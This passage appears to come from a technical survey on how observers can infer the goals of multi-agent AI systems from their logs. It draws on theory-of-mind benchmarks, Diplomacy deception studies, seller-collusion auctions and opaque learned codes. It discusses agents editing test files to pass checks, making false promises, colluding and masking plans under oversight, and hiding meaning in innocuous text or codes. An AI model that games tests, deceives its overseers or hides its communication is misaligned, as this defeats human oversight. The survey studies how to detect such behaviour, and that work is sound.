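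Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, built a method called PIP-ToM to prevent this mistake. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard, said and did. Evidence can change the score of a hypothesis about Jessica only if it was available to her and bears on the belief or goal in question. The method multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if such evidence fits the hypothesis and below 1 if it doesn't.

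Software logs may make this easier than household videos do, since they often record which files an agent opened and when. If an agent writes "all tests pass" but the log shows it never opened the latest results, the observer has reason to suspect carelessness before deceit.

### Why later scores are higher

By 2026, the best methods answered MuMA-ToM questions about as accurately as people. The scores in the next table come from Liao and colleagues, except PDDL-MIND's, which comes from *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

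| Observer | Help or hinder | All |
|---|---|---|
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| People | 94.4 | 93.5 |

The overall lead of PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 over people is too small to mean much. The figure for people comes from 270 answers by 18 participants, so chance could move it by a point or two. The lead also comes from questions about what one person thinks the other wants, where PIP-ToM scores 96.7% and people score 87.1%. PIP-ToM is still about five points behind people at judging whether someone is helping or hindering, which matters most to an observer who suspects deceit.

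Part of the improvement comes from better models. When Liao and colleagues tested models without any added method, GPT-4o answered 57.0% of the help-or-hinder questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 84.7%. The trouble detecting lies that Shi and colleagues found was therefore partly a limitation of 2024 models, and an observer with a current model has less need for LIMP's indirect method.

LIMP always uses the same three mental variables, which its designers had to choose. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that removes some of this preparation by proposing its own set of variables. The program also decides which time steps matter, runs inverse planning, and revises the set based on the result. This could help an observer of real agents, because nobody can list in advance everything that might explain a log. But AutoToM needs a capable underlying model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model,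 it scored 37.8% on MuMA-ToM, below the 48.3% that Qwen scored alone. PIP-ToM scored 85.1% with the same model.

Yi and colleagues doubt that these benchmarks mainly test reasoning about other minds. PDDL-MIND has a language model translate each story into a formal list of actions. An ordinary program then executes the actions and tracks where everything is, who has seen it and who has heard which statement. The language model uses this record to answer the question. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-4o scored 41.8% when it reasoned step by step on the original material, 79.6% with the formal list of actions and 88.8% with the full record. Yi and colleagues conclude that the models' failures were mostly in reading the story and tracking its events, and that the models were better at inferring beliefs than their scores suggested.

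By contrast, giving GPT-4o the correct list of actions hardly helped it in Shi and colleagues' test. The two studies presented the actions in different forms, which may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o on its own also scored 41.8%, 50.6% and 63.6% in the three studies, so a ten-point gap between methods tested by different groups may reflect how the groups presented the questions. Yi and colleagues also examined by hand 40 of their method's remaining errors on MuMA-ToM and a benchmark about one person's actions. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model still drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, it decided that a woman who had seen some chips and left them where they were must have been looking for chips.

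PDDL-MIND's record-keeping program handles seven kinds of action, including opening, grabbing, asking and telling, and the researchers specified the effects of each by hand. That is enough for a simulated house, but a coding agent can run almost any command, and the command's effects may depend on files that don't appear in the log.

High scores on questions may also overstate how well a model can use the answers. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a team in a simulated household, where each agent had private information and could send only limited messages. On the hardest tasks, seven leading models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about beliefs, but none completed a task reliably enough to score above zero. The result doesn't transfer directly to outside observers, because these models were participants. But an observer who plans to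 let a program intervene in a team should test the interventions as well as the program's answers.

### Which tests include messages?

Among this section's benchmarks that make the model an observer, only MuMA-ToM combines messages with actions and lets the messages be false. However, some of its scenes contain no conversation, and the published scores average over scenes with and without it. A method could therefore raise its overall score without getting better at judging what people say. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of such tests, that MuMA-ToM is also limited to two people, three social goals and synthetic video.

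The sequel to the maze experiment, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), has no messages between players. It presents LIRAS, a program that uses a language model to turn a written description of a situation into a planning model, then runs inverse planning on the agents' actions. The description gives the observer the rules, for example whether a key works once or many times. In 30 scenes with a two-player team, LIRAS's judgements correlated with people's at 0.78. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, reached 0.81 without any planning program, and GPT-4o reached 0.36.

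The rules affected o3 more than LIRAS. When the researchers told observers of a single player that each key could open any number of doors, o3's correlation with people was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. An observer needs to know what agents can do to make sense of their words or actions, and o3 did not always work this out from an unusual rule. LIRAS's designers say that it can't yet deal adequately with competition between agents.

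Some models also fail to revise their answers as actions accumulate. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible goals and part of one agent's plan, in tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely. They compared the models with a conventional program that looks for *landmarks*, which are actions that any agent must take to reach a given goal. The program favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

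| Share of the plan observed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Landmark program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 45% |
| 50% | 36% | 45% | 69% |
| 100% | 45% | 79% | 99% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on general knowledge about which goals are likely. GPT-5.4 used the extra evidence only when it had seen most of the plan. In the maze experiment, with four possible goals and no instruction, people's accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.92.

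An observing program that behaves like GPT-4o would be a poor choice for the repository, where an edit to the test file should sharply change its estimate of the group's goal. This experiment had no messages, so it doesn't show whether such a program would keep a declared goal as its estimate after reading a message that declared it. An observer can test this by giving the program old logs in stages, with and without the messages, and checking how much its estimate changes after each action.

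### Overhearing the same words

An observer who reads every message may still understand less than the agents. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person tell another, the matcher, how to arrange twelve abstract figures. Each pair repeated the task several times with the same figures. In the first experiment, other people listened to recordings of the conversations and tried to arrange the figures. These overhearers did worse than the matchers, although they heard the same words.

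Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) take this to support the theory that people in a conversation work together to establish what each expression refers to. A matcher who is unsure can ask, "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" and the director can confirm or add something. On this account, the two stop explaining once the matcher has understood. An overhearer who needs one more detail can't ask for it, and the pair may later use a shorter name for the figure that depends on that detail.

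Agents in a repository do the same when they settle on a phrase such as "the rounding thing" for a fault they fully described only once. They do this without trying to hide anything from the observer, so a search for signs of deceit won't find it.

A risk of misreading weakens every message. In the repository, "we are repairing the fault" had a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of repair. Suppose the agents use a less explicit sentence, and the observer has a 20% chance of taking it to mean this when it means something else that either kind of group would write with a probability of 0.45. The ratio then becomes

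$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.45}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.73}{0.17} \approx 4.3$$

and the message raises the probability of repair from 0.28 to 0.63 instead of 0.76. The observer should apply this discount even to a group that is certainly honest.

An engineer with a complete log has some advantages over a person listening to a tape. The engineer can search for the first use of a phrase and see what the addressee did after reading it. In the mazes, viewers who had missed the instruction caught up by watching the robot carry it out, and an observer who has misunderstood a message can often recover in the same way. The engineer could also ask the agents what they meant, and so become an addressee rather than an overhearer, but the agents would then know that somebody is reading their messages.

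Reading more of the log may not help an AI observer as much. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes a version of Schober and Clark's task in which models that handle both images and text read transcripts of people matching cards and tried to pick out the same cards. Each pair of people referred to the same objects over several rounds, so the models had the chance to learn the pair's private names for them. None of the models, including GPT-4o, improved consistently from round to round. Newer models may do better, and an observer can check this with existing logs. A program that has learned what a group's phrases mean should be able to predict from a message what the addressee did next, and its predictions should be more accurate later in the log.

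## Experiments that compare agents' messages with their actions

Researchers wrote the messages in the maze and household tests, so the scores measure how well observers interpret messages but not how often real senders mean what they write. To measure how often senders mean it, researchers need players who choose their own words in a game or task with known payoffs or instructions. They can then compare the players' messages with their actions.

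### Promises and moves in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a country and try to capture 18 of the 34 territories called supply centres. Every turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and then all reveal their orders at the same time, which don't have to match what they agreed. Two players who attack a third together share a group goal while their alliance lasts, but either may betray the other because each wants to win alone.

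For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games between people and had the senders label their own messages as true or false. The senders labelled 842 of 17,289 messages (about 5%) as lies, so an observer who believed every message would have been right about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how reliable the messages were, because many of them were small talk and a betrayal may need only one lie.

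Comparing messages with orders would not have exposed most of these lies either. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the lies by keyword and found only 286 about moves. In others, the sender feigned loyalty, gave a false excuse or withheld information. More than half of the lies fitted none of these groups.

CICERO, a program Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, is useful here because it forms a plan before it writes messages. According to Meta AI, it predicts what every player will do, refines the prediction by planning, and chooses intended moves for itself and its partner. It then generates several messages from those intentions and filters out any that don't fit them. In 40 online games against people, it sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

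A player built like this can still send messages that don't match its moves, for two reasons, though its design should make it easy to read. First, a message may not fit the plan even when it is sent. According to USC ICT's *Meta’s algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, Diplomacy experts rated about 10% of CICERO's messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game. Second, the plan may change after the message is sent. In an online question session, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie. This is the developers' own description, and an ally who relies on an outdated promise loses territory whether or not the deception was intentional.

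To measure how often words and moves differed, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of CICERO. People entered the moves they were planning before each round of talks. They labelled their own messages as true, false or neutral, and marked the incoming messages that they thought were lies. A program translated the English messages into moves and reported a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders:

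$$BC(a_{\text{msg}}, A_{\text{final}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}} \notin A_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table gives the counts, with each percentage taken from the messages between that kind of sender and that kind of recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Lies, by the sender's label | Lies suspected by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
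| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |

People lied to CICERO more than twice as often as they lied to one another, yet they broke slightly fewer commitments to it. A count of broken commitments is therefore a poor measure of deceit. It misses lies about loyalty or about other players, and it includes promises that the sender meant at the time. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the program used to detect broken commitments found 71% of the real ones, and only 51% of those it reported were real. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

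These rates are also lower than the share of promises that players broke, because the totals include messages that contained no promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from the earlier human games and found that about half were not about moves. Of the others, only 598 gave full information about a move, and most of the rest left out something that the players could work out from the board, such as which unit was meant. An observer who had the messages but not the board would often not have known what a player had promised.

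The recipients' suspicions were very weak evidence of lying. People identified five of the 45 lies that other people told them, but they also suspected 157 messages that were not lies. A suspicion therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of a lie, and this figure is rough because it rests on five messages. People also suspected CICERO twice as often as they suspected one another, although it broke fewer commitments. They knew they were playing against a program, which may have made them more suspicious.

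The moves that people entered before the talks also show whether a message changed what its recipient did. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and CICERO in 10.9% of its attempts with people. A proposal is therefore good evidence of what the sender wants the recipient to do, but until the recipient accepts it, it is weak evidence of what the pair will do.

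### Checking who would gain from an offer

The 2025 follow-up looked for lies by asking who would profit from them. Wongkamjan and colleagues took messages in which player *j* asks player *i* to make a move *â*ᵢ and promises to make a move *â*ⱼ in return. CICERO contains a value function *u*, which estimates how well a player will do after any combination of moves. They used it to compare the offer with *a*ᵢ, the move that *i* would otherwise make, and *a*ⱼ, a move that *j* might make instead of keeping the promise:

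$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j) \\
\text{Switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j) \\
\text{Edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Bait is what the recipient expects to gain by accepting the offer if the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it. Edge is what a sender who plans to break the promise gains when the recipient accepts. A small neural network combines these three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording and classifies the message as a lie or not.

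The test used 1,000 messages from the human games, 80 of them lies, and compared the method with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. In one version, Llama was given the board, the message and the orders CICERO would give in the sender's place, and labelled the message deceptive or not. In another, it counted how many of the proposed orders differed from CICERO's and reported a lie if at least half did. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the published precision figures.

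| Method | Share of lies found | Share of reports that were correct | Likelihood ratio of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function and wording | 24% | 95% | about 220 |
| Llama, direct judgement | 55% | 9.5% | 1.2 |
| Llama, comparison with CICERO's orders | 6.5% | 15% | 2.0 |

The first method flagged only 20 messages as lies, one of them wrongly. Its ratio is therefore very uncertain, but a flag was clearly strong evidence of a lie. A message it did not flag still had a 6% chance of being a lie, compared with 8% before the check, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence of honesty. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit move, so the method had no offer to evaluate.

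When Llama judged the messages directly, it classified 45.5% of them as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it relied too heavily on CICERO's orders and treated proposals that differed from them as contradictions, although a Diplomacy player usually has many reasonable moves. A current model would probably do better, but an observer of any group could make the same mistake. If an agent announces a step that the observer's planning model didn't predict, the planning model may be incomplete.

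In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three numbers measure the opportunity to deceive, and some players don't take it. On a larger collection of games between people and CICERO, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the method's reports and 28% of those from Llama's comparison. The reviewers saw only the messages and the final orders, so they would have counted an honest change of plan as deception.

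An observer of the repository can ask the same three questions about an offer such as "approve my change now and I'll restore the original test file afterwards". The teammate gains from approving if the agent keeps its promise, but is left with a program that is still broken if it doesn't. An agent that only wants the tests to pass gets its change accepted either way. This makes the offer worth checking, unlike a request such as "please read line 40".

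### Sellers who agree to raise prices

Researchers can also study agents that might cooperate against others, such as sellers against buyers. In a double auction, buyers post the prices they will pay and sellers post the prices they will accept. If the researchers set each seller's costs and each buyer's valuation, they can calculate what competing sellers would charge. They can then compare the goal the sellers state in their messages to one another with the prices they post. Prices that stay above the competitive level can reveal that the sellers aim to collude.

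Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents as sellers in double auctions, and varied whether the sellers could communicate and whether they faced oversight. Sellers with similar costs may ask similar prices without any agreement, so comparing sellers who could communicate with those who could not helps show whether communication affected prices. Comparing messages and prices with and without oversight can help detect masking, because oversight may change what sellers write without changing the prices they ask.

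| Sellers' messages under oversight | Prices under oversight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop mentioning high prices | Stay high | The sellers are masking |
| Stop mentioning high prices | Fall | Oversight has deterred collusion |
| Still plan high prices | Fall | The sellers have lost the will or the ability to carry out the plan |
| Still plan high prices | Stay high | The sellers haven't noticed the oversight or don't respond to it |

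An observer who read only the messages could not tell masking from deterrence, since the sellers stop mentioning high prices in both cases.

*Colosseum* (2026) reports that agents who plan collusion in text often don't carry it out. In those cases, an observer who read only the messages would have concluded that the group was colluding, even though its actions did not fit that goal. The usual worry is the opposite, that agents' messages will look better than their actions.

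Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of sellers has a 20% chance of going on to collude, and that 80% of groups that will collude write a collusive plan. An observer who assumes that only 2% of other groups write one would raise the chance of collusion to 91% after reading a plan. If 40% of other groups write such plans and then drop them, the same plan raises the chance only to 33%. The observer would still have good reason to watch prices closely, and might also want to know why the agents wrote the plan.

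Experiments with known instructions can supply the numbers that an observer of real agents lacks. In the repository, the message "we are repairing the fault" had a probability of 0.1 + 0.7*q* from a group that only wants the tests to pass, where *q* is the probability that the group is masking. Suppose researchers instruct many groups to pursue that goal and tell half of them that engineers read the log. If 10% of the unobserved groups and 45% of the observed ones write the message, then

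$$q = \frac{0.45 - 0.1}{0.7} = 0.5$$

and the message's likelihood ratio on an observed log is 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. The estimate may not carry over to agents that adopted the goal without being told to. An agent that is following an instruction may see no reason to hide it, in which case the experiment would make *q* look too low.

### What teammates write to each other and to themselves

The Diplomacy players and the sellers had reasons to mislead somebody. Studying a team whose members gain by working together shows how far messages and private notes differ when agents have no such reason. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in ALEM, a survival game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight.

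Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts the work and another must finish it within a short time. At each step, an agent can broadcast a message to its teammates and write in a private scratchpad, which it sees again at the next step. Most of the models also write a reasoning trace before they act. The game gives separate scores for achievements that need coordination and those that don't, each as a percentage of the maximum.

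Tessera and colleagues sampled 2,396 steps from teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro and teams of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the 7,167 pieces of text from these steps without being told which model wrote them, and recorded what each text did. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained each item.

| Item | Gemini: message | Gemini: scratchpad | Gemini: reasoning | Gemma: message | Gemma: scratchpad | Gemma: reasoning |
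|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | 39.1 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 30.6 | 18.6 | 42.9 |
| Task for a particular teammate | 41.1 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| Timing relative to teammates | 35.7 | 21.7 | 32.3 | 21.7 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| Plan with at least two future steps | 50.6 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 60.2 |

Joint targets appeared in 39.1% of Gemini's messages but only 24.6% of its scratchpad entries. The difference seems to come from how Gemini used the scratchpad. It mostly listed its own next moves there, and it had little reason to write down a request it had already sent to a teammate. Its reasoning traces mentioned joint targets about as often as its messages did, which is evidence against the idea that Gemini talked about cooperation in public but gave it less weight in private.

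Omissions in the other direction were also common. In about 40% of the cases where Gemma's reasoning contained a plan, neither its scratchpad nor its message did. For Gemini, the figure was about 11%. Agents with no evident reason to hide anything often leave their plans out of their messages, so an observer should give much more weight to a private plan that contradicts a message than to one the message omits.

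The agents also relied on their messages to coordinate. In the hardest version of the game, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when the researchers removed communication, and Gemma's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Their scores on other tasks changed much less. By contrast, in 180 games among copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that replacing random messages with meaningful ones about moves gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from no effect. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. If a group does equally well with random messages, an observer has less reason to think that its messages contain its plan.

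An observer who read only the messages in ALEM would probably have identified a team's shared goal, though Tessera and colleagues compared the messages with one another and did not match each one to the moves that followed. The observer would also have greatly overestimated the team's success. On tasks that give no reward unless the agents act in the same step, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and no other model earned more than 9%.

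Some actions that looked cooperative, such as trading items, were misleading too. GPT-5.4 teams traded more often than any other, 48.9 times per game compared with 29.3 for Gemini, but their coordination score in the hardest version was only 4.2%, even though their score on other tasks was the second highest among the language models.

Agents could also use planning language and still coordinate poorly. When Gemma's reasoning was switched off, the share of its scratchpad entries containing words such as "next" or "will" rose from 37% to 74%, while its coordination score fell from 8.8% to 5.5%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that Gemma was using the scratchpad to replace the missing reasoning.

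The percentages in the table come from coding by a single model, which belongs to the same family as one of the two models it assessed. Its coding was fairly consistent when it recoded a tenth of the texts, but nobody compared it with human coding. Gemini's reasoning was available only as a summary, which may have left out joint targets or plans in the full text.

### Four reasons why words and actions differ

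An agent in the repository writes "I will restore the original test file" and then finishes the task without restoring it. The agent may have lied, changed its plan, failed through incompetence, or written a sentence that usually appears at this point without having any plan behind it. The observer needs to know which, because each has a different implication for the declared goal.

| Cause | When the agent wrote the message | Observations that favour this cause | Implication for the declared goal |
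|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | It planned to do something else | A private plan contradicts the message, and false messages are more common where they pay | It is probably false |
| Changed plan | It meant what it wrote | Early steps fit the message, then new information arrives | It was true until the change |
| Incompetence | It meant what it wrote, and still does | The agent tries and fails, or tries again | It may well be true |
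| Familiar script | It had no plan to match the words | The same words appear when the facts are different, and no steps follow | The message is no evidence for it |

Deceit and a changed plan can leave the same messages and the same final actions. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend itself against France without telling England. England sees a broken promise. The two explanations differ in what Germany intended when it agreed, so an observer needs a record of its intention from that moment. The moves that people entered before the talks are too early to provide this, because a player may have honestly changed plans during the conversation. The senders' own labels are better evidence, but few agents outside an experiment will provide them.

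CICERO logs the intended moves behind each message. If a message matches the intended moves but the final order differs, the plan changed. If the message doesn't match them, the fault is most likely in the part of the program that turns intentions into sentences. A reasoning trace can provide a similar record for a language-model agent, but the model writes the trace too, and some developers show only a summary.

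Without any such record, an observer can check whether false messages depend on incentives. Deceit should become more common when agents gain more from it or are less likely to be punished, whereas clumsy agents should make about as many mistakes in either case. People told CICERO more lies than they told one another, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because people believed CICERO did not hold grudges. An honest player may also change plans when offered a better deal, but has less reason to keep the change secret from the old ally.

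An agent that fails through incompetence usually leaves evidence that it tried. In ALEM, one agent found that it had tried to move west several times without leaving its square because a solid construction site blocked it. Another told its teammates that it had failed to make a pickaxe and was trying again. In the hardest version, an agent without the right specialism succeeds at such a task only 10% of the time, so some failures are bad luck. The message itself can also be wrong. In a published example, Gemini, playing as agent 0, said it would stand to the west of a tree, but in the same message told agent 0, itself, to stand to the north.

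A team can coordinate badly even when its members are competent. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams that each combined three different models, and all six scored lower on coordination than the same models averaged in single-model teams. The researchers suggest that different models may differ in their conventions for communicating and in how far ahead they plan. An agent in such a team may do exactly what it meant by "ready" while its teammate waits for something else.

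An observer can test whether agents are following a familiar script by changing the facts and seeing whether their words or responses change too. Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested listeners this way in *Doing Things with Words*, using 200 simulated scenes played by GPT-4o mini. The model chose the listener's action from four options. In one scene, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, the question is a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If both know, and each knows that the other does, it is more likely a real question about whether the window still opens.

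GPT-4o mini often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. Lombardi and Lenci infer that earlier signs of social reasoning in such models may have come from shallow statistical associations. This gives limited support to the idea that agents' talk follows scripts. The model may instead have tried to reason about the beliefs and failed. The experiment also tested how the model responded to a sentence, not why it would write one, and used a small model from 2024.

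A model trained on many stories about price-fixing may write collusive plans that it doesn't carry out because, when cast as one of several sellers, it writes the dialogue such a story calls for. If so, it should write similar plans even when it has no control over prices. If instead its goal is to collude but it can't keep its prices consistent, the auction log should show attempts to raise prices, and the plans should disappear when it has no control over them.

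The observer can use Bayes' rule to combine such clues in the case of the promised test file. Suppose the log shows no attempt to restore the file, and the agent's final report doesn't mention the promise. The table gives invented probabilities for both observations under each cause, assuming the observations are independent once the cause is known.

| Cause | Prior | No attempt | Not mentioned | Posterior |
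|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Changed plan | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Incompetence | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Familiar script | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

The probability of deceit has doubled, but the agent is still more likely to be following a familiar script. The observer could run the same agent on a similar task in which nobody has touched the test file, so there is nothing to restore. Assuming the agent would still promise to restore the file with a probability of 0.6 if it is following a script and 0.05 otherwise, seeing the promise would raise the probability of a script to 0.93 and lower that of deceit to 0.03. If the agent doesn't make the promise, the two explanations become about equally likely, at 0.30 for a script and 0.31 for deceit.

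In that second case the observer would have to look at the agent's incentives. If a teammate had refused to approve the change until it saw the promise, the agent would have had a reason to lie. If the teammate had already approved the change, the agent would have had little to gain from a false promise, and an honest change of plan would be more plausible than it first seemed.

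## Experiments on messages an observer cannot read

The senders in the experiments so far wrote in English, so an observer could read a message even if they doubted it. Agents can also use an *opaque channel*, whose traffic the observer can detect but not interpret.

An observer may be unable to read agents' messages for several reasons. Agents that developers train together from scratch may settle on a *learned code*, such as strings of bits, that has no dictionary. Agents that write in English may use shorthand that depends on shared context, which makes it harder for outsiders to understand. They may also compress or encode a file, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and the observer then needs the program that reverses the encoding. Developers can also connect language models so that they exchange internal states, the numbers a model computes before it chooses any words. Even innocuous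 text can carry a hidden meaning, as Cope and McBurney note in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025), so a readable log may not show everything the agents communicated.

### Signalling without listening

Before trying to decode a message, an observer can ask whether it matters to the agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where the messages an agent receives change its behaviour.

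Their main measure of signalling is *speaker consistency*, which is how much an agent's message *m* reveals about its own next action *a*:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The observer estimates the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together. The result is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated, and at most 0.69 if the agent has two actions.

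Applying the same formula to one agent's message and the other agent's action gives a measure of listening, but it can fail to detect listening. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other picks the best reply for that round's payoffs. Over many rounds with random payoffs, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often, so the measure is 0 even though the listener uses every message. Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the *causal influence of communication*. The observer changes only the message in a round and calculates how much the receiver's action probabilities shift.

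Pairs of small neural networks were trained to play games in which each player could send a message before acting. Both players saw the payoffs, which changed at random every round. The table gives speaker consistency for games of three sizes.

| Version of the experiment | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random message instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
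| No training of the part that writes messages | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents seemed to be announcing their moves, but they did so just as consistently when the receiver never saw the messages, so the announcements can't have developed because they were useful. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the two-action games and nearly all the larger ones.

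The signals came from how Lowe and colleagues built the agents. One network produced both the message and the action, and its last layer grouped situations by the action the agent was about to take. Any message computed from that layer was likely to vary with the action, even when the researchers hadn't trained the part that produced the message. Receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other player's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

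A language model also uses the same network to produce its messages and actions, so something similar could happen in the repository. If an agent always writes "K7" before it edits a test file, the observer can use "K7" to predict the edit. That doesn't show that the agent is coordinating with its teammate, because the teammate may ignore the message.

Researchers define listening in different ways. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of learned codes, counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. An observer who can't see inside the agents has to rely on changes in behaviour.

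### Working out a code from its use

If messages do depend on what the sender sees, an observer can try to translate them. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, match a coded message to an English phrase if both would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. For a message *z*, a sender in situation *x*ₐ and a listener in situation *x*_b, the belief is

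$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)$$

Their program computes this for the coded message and for phrases that people used in the same game. It then chooses the phrase that produces beliefs closest to those the coded message produces, averaged over the contexts where the message is likely to occur.

The researchers also considered matching messages by the actions they cause, but rejected this, using an example with three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", depending on the shape's size. Matching by beliefs translates "hexagon" as "many". But the hexagon is large, and only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, so matching by actions translates "hexagon" as "few". That translation would help a player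 win but mislead an observer about what the sender knew.

In one test, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages, and used them to build a simulated human listener. Given translated messages from the trained agents, the listener was right 57% of the time about which of two situations the sender had been in, compared with 50% for random translations. The agents themselves were right 85% of the time. Translation worked better in simpler games about colours and birds.

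The method also requires the observer to know how likely the sender is to send each message in each situation, and it can only translate a message into a phrase that people have already used for that task.

### A gridworld example

Cope and McBurney drop the requirement that the observer can see the sender's situation. In their example, a speaker sees which square of a grid is the goal and sends four bits to a listener, who has to walk there. The team loses a point for every step before the listener arrives, so a rational listener never wastes a move. The observer sees the message and the moves, but not the goal or the listener's starting square.

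Suppose the grid is four-by-four, so there are 16 possible goals. The speaker sends "0011", and the listener moves right, right and up. To move right twice, the listener must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, so the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns. A rational listener wouldn't move up from the top row, so it must have started in one of the bottom three rows. The goal must therefore be in one of the top three rows, which leaves six possible squares.

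If the code is fixed, later uses of "0011" narrow this down. The next two rows of the table are invented.

| Moves after "0011" | Goals that fit these moves | Goals that fit every row so far |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | Two right-hand columns, top three rows | 6 |
| Right, right, right | Right-hand column | 3 |
| Up, up, up | Top row | 1 |

The observer can now translate "0011" as "go to the top right-hand corner", without ever having seen the goal.

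This reasoning assumes that the listener makes no mistakes, so a single wasted step could permanently remove the true goal from the list. An observer of real agents would do better to use the noisy-rational rule.

Cope and McBurney trained a program to do this decoding on a five-by-five grid. It found 12 of the 25 goals exactly, missed 12 by one square and missed the last by two. The conditions were favourable because the program had access to the reward, the demonstrations came from the same policy it used as its model of a rational listener, and every goal had one message whose meaning never depended on context. A phrase like "the rounding thing" would not meet the last condition, because its meaning does depend on context.

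### Counting the same actions twice

The observer used the moves to translate "0011", so counting both the message and the moves as evidence of the goal would count the moves twice. This mistake is easy to miss because the translated message seems to confirm what the observer already believed.

To avoid it, the observer can treat the code itself as unknown. If *c* stands for a possible dictionary, then for a message *z* and actions *a*

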